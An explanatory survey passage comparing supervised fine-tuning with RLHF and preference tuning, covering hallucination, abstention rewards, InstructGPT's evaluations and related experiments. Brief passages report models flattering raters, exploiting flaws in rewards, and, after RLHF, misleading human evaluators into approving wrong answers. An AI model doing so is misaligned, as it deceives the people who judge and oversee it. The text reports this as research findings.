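Judging works worst when errors are hard to see. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, discussed this in a public lecture on 19 April 2023, available from Berkeley News as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said that long answers usually mix correct and incorrect statements, and that a hundred lines of code may contain just one error. Raters may lack the information to check a claim, so they approve "what's convincing, what sounds right". The same weakness lets a model earn approval by flattering its raters. Schulman also said that labellers were finding it very hard to keep up with the models.

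How much easier it is to judge an answer than to write one depends on the task and on the judge's tools. Finding a subtle bug by reading the code can be as hard as writing the program correctly, but running a good set of tests may expose it in seconds.

### Training a model to state facts it lacks

Demonstrators write from their own knowledge, which may differ from the model's. Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) describes the consequences for behaviour cloning, another name for imitation training such as SFT. An expert who already knows the relevant facts rarely asks for them, so a model that copies the expert will also rarely ask. Where it lacks a fact, it will guess and proceed as confidently as if it knew. If the model knows more than the demonstrator, it will instead learn to look up things it already knows.

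Gao argued that reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to match its confidence to its knowledge, because overconfidence and underconfidence both reduce its reward. He also warned that a model can exploit flaws in the reward. He considered the usual KL penalty a poor safeguard because it discourages useful corrections to a model's confidence as strongly as any other change.

In his lecture, Schulman applied the argument to facts, comparing a pretrained network to a store of linked facts and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers out of it. For example, a demonstration might answer "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with "Solo". This teaches the model to report a stored fact if it learned the answer in pretraining, but to make up a plausible title if it did not. Training a model to give wrong answers to questions it could have answered teaches it to withhold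 information. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, because the small model has stored fewer of the facts in them.

He still saw a use for demonstrations, which can show a model how to express doubt, question a false premise or admit an error. In his account, reinforcement learning is needed to teach the model when to do so.

Goldberg restated the argument more strongly the same month. He had already considered two other arguments against SFT. The first was that SFT penalises a model for valid answers worded differently from the demonstration, which he found unconvincing because SFT works well in practice. The second, which he found more persuasive, was that demonstrations never show a learner that its own idea is wrong. A careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, but not if the learner can propose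 answers and be told whether they are correct. He still gave most weight to the argument about missing knowledge.

That argument applies only when a user wants facts from the model's own memory, not when the user wants a story or a summary of a supplied text. For factual questions, Goldberg concluded that developers must use reinforcement learning, by which he meant any training in which an external judge scores the model's answers. He acknowledged that a model may never say "I don't know", in which case the judge cannot reward it for doing so, and he suggested starting with some SFT on such replies.

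Readers of the note raised two objections. One reader pointed out that InstructGPT invented facts more often after RLHF than after SFT alone. Another asked why a model would learn to guess instead of storing the new fact, since training adjusts the whole network.

Comparisons could in theory teach a model when to abstain, even if the raters have no idea what it knows. Suppose raters always prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. On questions of a kind that the model gets right with probability $p$, its answer will win a share $p$ of the comparisons. A reward model that recognises the kind of question, but cannot tell which answers are right, will then learn a reward gap of

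$$r(\text{answer}) - r(\text{"I don't know"}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The gap is positive only if $p$ is above one half. If both replies start out equally likely, preference tuning will favour answering when the model is usually right and abstaining when it is usually wrong.

However, these verdicts fix the model's confidence threshold for answering at 50%. A hospital might want a model to answer only when it is 90% sure, but the verdicts record only which reply is better, not by how much. Schulman identified this as a weakness of OpenAI's ranking-based reward model.

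### Experiments on invented facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether new facts in SFT data make a model less accurate on questions it could already answer. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places and organisations. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked each one 170 times with varied prompts and settings. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

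The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the peak of accuracy on separate development questions, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered other questions less accurately. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the base model had reliably known, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

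The damage grew in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. It also spread to unrelated subjects, so learning where unfamiliar places are could worsen answers about who founded a company. The model did store the new facts but became less accurate about others, which answers the objection that it could simply store them. The results also limit Schulman's claim, since the damage appeared mainly when training continued too long. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model and did not test preference tuning.

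The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. The model may have learned a habit of guessing, as Schulman suggested, or the new facts may have interfered with old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged what it had learned about others in pretraining, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned names became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Both results fit interference at least as well as they fit a habit of guessing.

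Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that models learn how to guess. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they reasoned that a model cannot recall the answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns whatever response does best on average across them. It should later give the same kind of response to new unfamiliar questions. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one data set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

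Kang and colleagues used the same approach to teach a model to abstain through SFT alone. They replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels regardless of familiarity, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model when to abstain, provided that somebody first finds out which questions are unfamiliar to the model. This contradicts Goldberg's claim that developers must use reinforcement learning.

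Reinforcement learning did not guarantee honesty either. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points, but when abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions. It was right to do so, since answering gains points on average only when the chance of being correct exceeds 60%.

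Reward models had a similar problem. If all the unfamiliar answers in a reward model's training data were correct, it tended to score other unfamiliar answers as correct too. Kang and colleagues found that overly high scores did more harm than overly low ones, so they designed reward models that avoid overrating unfamiliar material. Language models trained with these reward models wrote more reliably factual biographies and plot summaries than those trained with SFT or with reinforcement learning using a standard reward model.

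Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared several methods directly. They took already post-trained models and trained them further on one set of factual questions. To make the "I don't know" demonstrations, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four sets of questions, answered without access to documents.

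| Method | Wrong | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no further training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 57.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

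SFT on correct answers stopped the model from abstaining and increased its errors, as Schulman's argument predicts. But reinforcement learning also stopped it from abstaining when the reward treated abstention like a wrong answer. Standard RLHF made the model wrong slightly more often than prompting did, although it did slightly better when the model could consult documents. Only the reward that scored abstention between a right and a wrong answer cut errors sharply while preserving nearly all the correct answers.

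Training on "I don't know" demonstrations was competitive with the three-level reward in some tests. A Qwen model trained on the demonstrations made slightly fewer errors than one trained with the reward, 11.3% against 12.9%, but gave about half as many correct answers. Training on the demonstrations also transferred badly to other tasks. When Wei and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to the Llama model trained this way, it abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. The Llama model trained with the three-level reward solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

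Such demonstrations also take work to prepare. *KARL* (2026) points out that developers have to probe each model separately, because each knows different facts, and that the resulting labels do not transfer well to another model. The labels can also become outdated as training changes what the model knows. Feedback on the model's current answers avoids this problem, since a judge needs to know only whether an answer is right, wrong or an admission of ignorance.

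In *TruthRL*, another model checked each answer against a reference, so the feedback was not preference data. Preference data can express the same ordering, however, and *TIAR* (2026) describes earlier work that used preference learning to teach models to choose "I don't know" where appropriate. The hallucination argument is therefore a reason to judge a model's own answers rather than rely on imitation, but not a reason to prefer comparisons to scores.

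Developers may still choose a reward that encourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. For a threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

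### Whether a judge is easier to learn than a writer

The generation-verification gap can exist for neural networks as well as for people, and Kalai and colleagues prove one version of it. They use a language model as a judge that accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and test the judge on an equal mixture of valid responses and random errors. If the base model is well fitted and there are many more possible errors than valid responses, it writes errors at least about twice as often as the judge misclassifies responses. For example, if the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the model writes errors at least about 20% of the time. Writing is harder in this sense because the model must in effect reject every wrong response it might have written.

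*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap to explain why RLHF and similar methods usually do better than DPO trained on a fixed data set. RLHF learns from the verdicts through a reward model, whereas DPO learns from them directly. RLHF's advantage is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the verdicts it learned from, and may contain less. The answers that the language model writes during RLHF add no human judgements either.

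The puzzle is sharper because Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes should lead to the same model under certain conditions. In the simplest case, there is no reference model, and the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that have the form $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some available language model $\pi$. Fitting the reward model to the verdicts then selects the same $\hat\pi$ as training the language model on them directly. The reinforcement learning step maximises the average reward plus the entropy $H(\pi)$, which rewards variety. Since

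$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\right] + H(\pi) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

the best choice is $\pi = \hat\pi$, and reinforcement learning only recovers the model that direct training had already found. This holds for any number of comparisons, provided that both kinds of training reach their exact optimum. With a reference model, RLHF and DPO also coincide if the language model is flexible enough to represent the best solution.

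Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using human preference data and Pythia, a family of open language models. They started every run from the same SFT model, and used DPO throughout to rule out differences between training algorithms. Offline DPO trained the language model directly on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the language model on the best and the worst.

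Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO when GPT-4o judged the final summaries. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human data. In the comparison starting from the SFT model, both methods trained for the same number of steps, so extra training does not explain the result. Online DPO also did better on a direct measure of the training objective, so it did not win merely by exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

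Swamy and colleagues examined five other explanations before turning to the generation-verification gap:

- **The model's own answers may be especially informative.** But the reward model that labels them learned only from the original comparisons, so the labels contain no new information about human preferences. In principle, one could even compute the best language model from the reward model without sampling any answers.
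- **Offline training may fail to keep the model close to the reference model.** Earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it. Swamy and colleagues also used the same form of penalty in both methods, and the gap remained.
- **Online training may present an easier optimisation problem.** Extra examples could help even if they are logically redundant, as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results.
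- **Reward models may make better use of varied data.** Swamy and colleagues repeated the experiment with comparisons between answers from the SFT model only, and online training still improved the offline model.
- **Reward models may generalise better to new answers.** They did, and they also predicted held-out verdicts from the original data better than DPO models did. But this does not explain why two networks with the same starting point and the same data should differ.

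The remaining explanation is that a model that judges summaries well is simpler than one that writes them well. To judge a route through a maze, for example, one only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas guiding someone through the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones, so a reward model can learn a simple way of judging summaries that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only language models that score well under some simple reward model, rather than every language model that could fit the data.

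DPO can't use this shortcut because it uses the same network to judge answers and to write them. The network scores an answer by the probabilities of its tokens, so the probability of the first token must already reflect the quality of everything that could follow it. Learning to judge answers this way is as hard as learning to write them.

Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. Reward models much smaller than the language model selected summaries almost as well as reward models of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is simple. They then looked for tasks where judging is little or no easier than writing. When the model had to write two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's words and their order match a reference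 summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference summary, and a network that knows it can write it out. Online training gave no improvement here, even though the offline model could still improve, as further offline training helped a little.

These tests support the explanation, but they also changed other things. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers them better, which would also reduce the advantage of online training. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have scored summaries poorly because it could not infer the reference summaries. The explanation also makes an untested prediction that the difference between online and offline training should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then fully determine the best writer. In the experiments, online training stayed about 10 to 12 percentage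 points ahead as the amount of data increased. Swamy and colleagues suggest that learning to write summaries directly would take far more comparisons than the data set contains.

Both methods in this study used preference data and started from a model trained on demonstrations, so the lead of 10 to 12 points is not evidence that models learn more from preferences than from demonstrations. If the explanation is right, the advantage comes from training a separate reward model and then training the language model against it. Collecting comparisons would not be enough to exploit the generation-verification gap, since offline DPO uses the same comparisons and does worse.

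A developer can also train a judge from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward that would explain the demonstrators' choices, then trains a model to maximise it. Swamy and colleagues cite studies in which this approach did better than ordinary SFT on the same kind of data. But just turning demonstrations into comparisons may not help. A method called SPIN treats each demonstration as the chosen answer and one of the model's own answers as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified version of SPIN has the same average update as SFT. When training lowers the probability of answers as often as the model writes them, the changes cancel out on average, because the probabilities must add up to one.

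## Human ratings of pretrained, supervised and preference-tuned models

Two OpenAI studies did much to persuade developers to use preference data. In both, people judged the outputs of base models, models trained only on demonstrations, and models also trained on comparisons. The first, in 2020, covered summaries, while the second, which introduced InstructGPT in 2022, covered almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for.

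### Summaries of Reddit posts

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these summaries as demonstrations to fine-tune GPT-style models. They then applied RLHF, using people's choices between pairs of summaries.

Raters chose between a model's summary of a post and the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries of a preference-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, but those of a supervised model about ten times as large only 43% of the time.

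A model that imitated the Reddit authors perfectly would win half of its comparisons with them. The supervised model was therefore near the limit of imitation, although always choosing the most likely summary might raise that limit a little. More demonstrations of the same kind would probably not have raised its win rate to 61%, but better ones might have, since Reddit users' summaries vary in quality. The study had no supervised model trained on a comparably large set of summaries by skilled writers.

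Length explains part of the result. The preference-tuned models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit authors did, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. After the researchers controlled for length, raters still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The model had no training on news, but with length controlled, raters scored its summaries of news articles above the human-written reference summaries, according to OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

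Stiennon and colleagues also tried maximising ROUGE overlap with human-written summaries, but people rated the results below those from maximising the reward model's score. The reward model was reliable only while the model being trained stayed close to the supervised model. When the KL penalty was too weak to keep it close, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

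### InstructGPT's training and win rates

Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to general requests. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out earlier OpenAI models in a web interface called the Playground. Almost half asked for a piece of writing, and others asked for answers, ideas or conversation. More than 96% were in English.

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote the demonstrations and ranked the model's answers. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Reinforcement learning used no further human labels. OpenAI trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

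The contractors then judged answers to prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. The table shows how often they preferred the largest InstructGPT to other models of the same size.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
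| GPT-3 after SFT on the contractors' demonstrations | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

A few-shot prompt starts with examples of the wanted behaviour. Two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 to find a good one, and the reward model was used to choose the best prompt. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with this prompt about as often as it beat the SFT model, although Ouyang and colleagues found that SFT was better than prompting overall.

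The 73% win rate over the SFT model is the most relevant one for judging preference data, because both models had learned from the contractors' demonstrations. It measures how often raters preferred InstructGPT, but not by how much.

FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, phrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Both models did worse than the one trained on contractors' demonstrations for 13,000 prompts, which raters preferred to the FLAN model about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this partly to the tasks, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So choosing suitable demonstrations improved the win rate almost as much as adding preference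 data did.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text supplied. GPT-3 did so in 41%. But this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from demonstrations alone. The missing figures appear in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 blog post that announced the models:

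| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The supervised model invented facts less than half as often as InstructGPT, so demonstrations alone reduced invented facts more than the full procedure did. These rates combine models of different sizes, which may be why InstructGPT's figure differs from the 21% in the paper.

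This result does not directly test Schulman's argument about invented facts, because the prompts supplied the facts. InstructGPT's rate may have been higher because OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. Reinforcement learning may therefore have favoured answers that looked useful but went beyond the supplied text. In the final evaluation, OpenAI told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

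The comparisons seem to have helped on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In the paper's automatic scoring of the largest models with a standard question-and-answer prompt, the SFT model gave true answers 52% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 27% of the time. It often avoided falsehoods by saying little. InstructGPT scored 71% and 69%, so nearly all its true answers were also informative. Two of the benchmark's creators pointed out to OpenAI that the automatic scoring overstated the gains from RLHF. Human ratings also showed an improvement over GPT-3, but a smaller one.

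The toxicity scores in the table are for models asked to continue a text respectfully. SFT had already produced most of the improvement. Without that request, InstructGPT scored 0.234, about the same as GPT-3 and worse than the SFT model's 0.211. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT scored 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.256 for the SFT model. Preference tuning had made the model more obedient, and therefore more toxic when a user asked for toxic text. Human raters also found the SFT model the least toxic, but they liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it wrote very short or broken text.

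InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. To measure bias, Ouyang and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in a detail such as "he" or "she". An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same probability, for an entropy of 1 bit. On Winogender, a set of sentences about occupations, GPT-3 and InstructGPT both scored 0.74, while the SFT model scored 0.50. A low score means that the model strongly favours one sentence in each pair, whether or not that sentence is the stereotypical one.

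### Lost benchmark performance

RLHF made the models worse at some standard tasks, a cost that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They reduced it by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, and the name InstructGPT refers to the resulting models. This training adds one term to the RLHF objective,

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right],$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text. The term rewards the model for continuing to predict web text well. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The table shows scores for the largest models with a few examples in the prompt.

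| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding the pretraining text reversed most of the losses and made raters like the answers only slightly less, but some losses remained. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, while InstructGPT scored 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

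Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, raising β to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and using GPT-3 itself as the reference model, but a small model still did not recover its scores on DROP and SQuADv2. This may be because the penalty applied only to answers to customers' prompts, which seldom resembled the benchmark questions.

Adding pretraining text may also have brought back some of the falsehoods in it. On the automatic TruthfulQA measure, 75% of the largest model's answers were both true and informative with plain RLHF, compared with 69% when it also trained on pretraining text. For the smallest model, the shares were 52% and 29%. Ouyang and colleagues warned that adding pretraining text could make unwanted behaviour found in that data more likely, and suggested filtering out toxic content.

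Better ratings have often come without better benchmark scores. Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works* notes that developers have historically not reported large effects of RLHF on traditional benchmarks.

### What else differed between the models

InstructGPT learned from the same demonstrations as the SFT model and also from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, so contractors put far more work into its training data. Its 73% win rate over the SFT model therefore does not show that comparisons improve a model more than demonstrations do. OpenAI did not train a model on an equally expensive set of additional demonstrations, although later experiments have used the same data for both methods.

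Training InstructGPT also took about twelve times as much computation as training the SFT model, but less than 2% as much as pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI argued that RLHF was a cheaper way to please its customers than building a larger model. This conclusion does not depend on whether the comparisons or the extra training caused the improvement.

Reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model than the one that was rated. OpenAI trained the rated model on the demonstrations 16 times over, but trained the starting model on them only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. How often the starting model invented facts is unknown, so the rise from 7.8% to 17.2% may not be entirely due to reinforcement learning.

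OpenAI used the reward model to select the final version of the supervised model, because the reward model's scores predicted human ratings better than validation loss did. The supervised model had therefore already benefited from preference data, which probably narrowed the gap between it and the preference-tuned model.

Another problem is that the contractors who ranked answers for training also judged the finished models, so a model could learn their tastes without becoming more useful to anyone else. To check for this, OpenAI hired contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original contractors. OpenAI also trained reward models on the rankings of some groups of contractors and tested them on others. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training.

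These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned individual raters' quirks. But the new contractors came from the same hiring firms. None of the raters had written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. OpenAI's instructions could also have given the raters a shared bias. For example, OpenAI told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the researchers suspected that this taught the model to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that it was impossible to predict accurately.

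### Later evaluations by people and AI judges

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, using demonstrations and model answers that contractors had rated highly. After InstructGPT, many people assumed the model had been trained with RLHF and credited RLHF with its abilities. In the forum discussion *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, participants disagreed about whether OpenAI had misled people, but several thought the mistake was easy to make. Choosing highly rated answers still relies on human judgement, so the model's success does not show that demonstrations alone are enough.

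Paul Christiano, a co-author of both OpenAI studies, thought RLHF had little commercial importance. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well". A reader objected that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on demonstrations of conversation, so its success alone cannot show how much RLHF contributed. A 73% win rate is compatible with Christiano's view if most of the wins were narrow.

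*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also found that annotators preferred RLHF models to supervised ones, for every type of question and in both Chinese and English. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the answers, and its judgements closely matched the annotators'. Using AI judges makes such tests much cheaper. But this agreement shows only that GPT-4 can predict what people like, and it may overlook the same mistakes they do.

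Some evaluations replaced the single verdict with several ratings. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) had people and language models give answers absolute scores on several criteria. Such scores can show that one quality has improved while another has declined, as when InstructGPT became more helpful but less accurate on supplied texts. They can also show whether both answers in a comparison are poor.

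Preference tuning does not always increase factual errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), human evaluators found that RLHF with ordinary preferences reduced factual errors in question answering. The researchers also tried feedback in which annotators marked particular faults within an answer. This produced more factual and complete answers than SFT on a full set of demonstrations, at a much lower annotation cost. Evaluators rated its answers better overall than those from ordinary preference tuning in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%. In this study, judging answers was therefore more efficient than writing them, and marking particular faults worked better than comparing whole answers.

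People can also rate a wrong answer highly because it is persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems, where the researchers could check correctness independently. Skilled evaluators judged answers from a model before and after RLHF. Approval rose more than correctness did, and the evaluators made more mistakes. They also accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF when the researchers compared only problems that both models had got wrong, which ruled out a difference in the number of wrong answers as the cause. An evaluation based only on approval would have counted the higher approval as an improvement.

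Developers can respond by collecting comparisons that target a particular fault. For GPT-4, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, along with additional comparisons to train its reward models. For tasks with a supplied text, GPT-4 generated the comparisons itself by listing the invented statements in one of its answers and then rewriting the answer without them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, production systems rarely go through RLHF only once, because developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and test prompts.

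## Experiments that compare demonstrations with preferences on the same data

People preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model that OpenAI compared it with, but InstructGPT's training data had also taken far more work to produce. Later experiments separate the form of the data from the amount. In some, researchers train one copy of a model on only the chosen answers from a set of preference pairs, as demonstrations, and another copy on the full pairs. Both copies learn from the same good answers, so any difference between them comes from the rejected answers and how the training uses them. In others, researchers fix the number of examples or the budget and vary how it is split between demonstrations and preferences.

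### Training on the chosen answers alone

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small base model, on the chosen replies from a public preference dataset on helpful and harmless conversation. The probability of the rejected replies, which they left out of the training, rose along with that of the chosen replies, and the model sometimes gave the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one.

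The two replies in a preference pair usually address the same question in the same chat-assistant style, so training a model to write one also makes it more likely to write the other. This is partly useful, because a base model first has to learn to reply to questions at all. But SFT on the chosen replies may do little to make the model favour the better reply over the worse one.

Hong and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the SFT loss and called the result odds ratio preference optimization, or ORPO:

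$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second term is the penalty, which falls as the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one.

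Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the ORPO version's answers to those of text-davinci-003 71.8% of the time, compared with 48.4% after SFT alone and 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO. The two baselines may have been poorly tuned, though. When the researchers gave Llama 2 the same SFT and DPO, its outputs were too poor to evaluate.

Rafailov and colleagues had included a similar baseline when they introduced DPO. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on the chosen replies from the same kind of conversations, then trained it further with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected replies. A model that imitated the chosen replies perfectly would tie with them. Of the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced replies that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen ones. The DPO model had more training than the baseline,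 but the extra training reused the same replies.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

A harder test uses chosen answers that are worse than what the model can already write, so imitating them should make the model worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that preference tuning on such pairs can still improve a model beyond the quality of the chosen answers, because the model can learn from the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, which they call the delta.

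They started from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated model answers, and removed every answer from models that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a public leaderboard. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data and averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it to 64.5. For the 3B model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, and DPO raised it to 59.0. The gains from DPO are small enough that chance may account for part of them, but the losses from SFT are too large for that.

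To see what the delta contributes, Geng and colleagues built a toy version of the problem in which quality meant the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. They trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings in chosen answers | Headings in rejected answers | Headings the model then wrote |
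|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings made the model write fewer headings, as expected from imitation. DPO used the same answers, each preferred over an answer with two headings, and made the model write so many that nearly every word became a heading. In the last two rows, which are controls, reversing the pairs nearly eliminated headings, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing. The increase therefore came from the difference within the pairs, not from DPO itself.

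The 81 headings also show that preference training can overshoot. The pairs recorded only that three headings are better than two, not how many would be too many, and DPO's pull towards the reference model did not prevent the excess. SFT on nine-heading answers also overshot, so in practice SFT does not always copy its data as closely as the mathematics suggests.

Geng and colleagues repeated the test with general quality in place of headings. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a smaller 3B model from the same family answered the same 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the score to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. By design, the training data contained no answers better than the 8B model could write. The 0.4-point gain is slight, but the results are in the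 order the hypothesis predicts.

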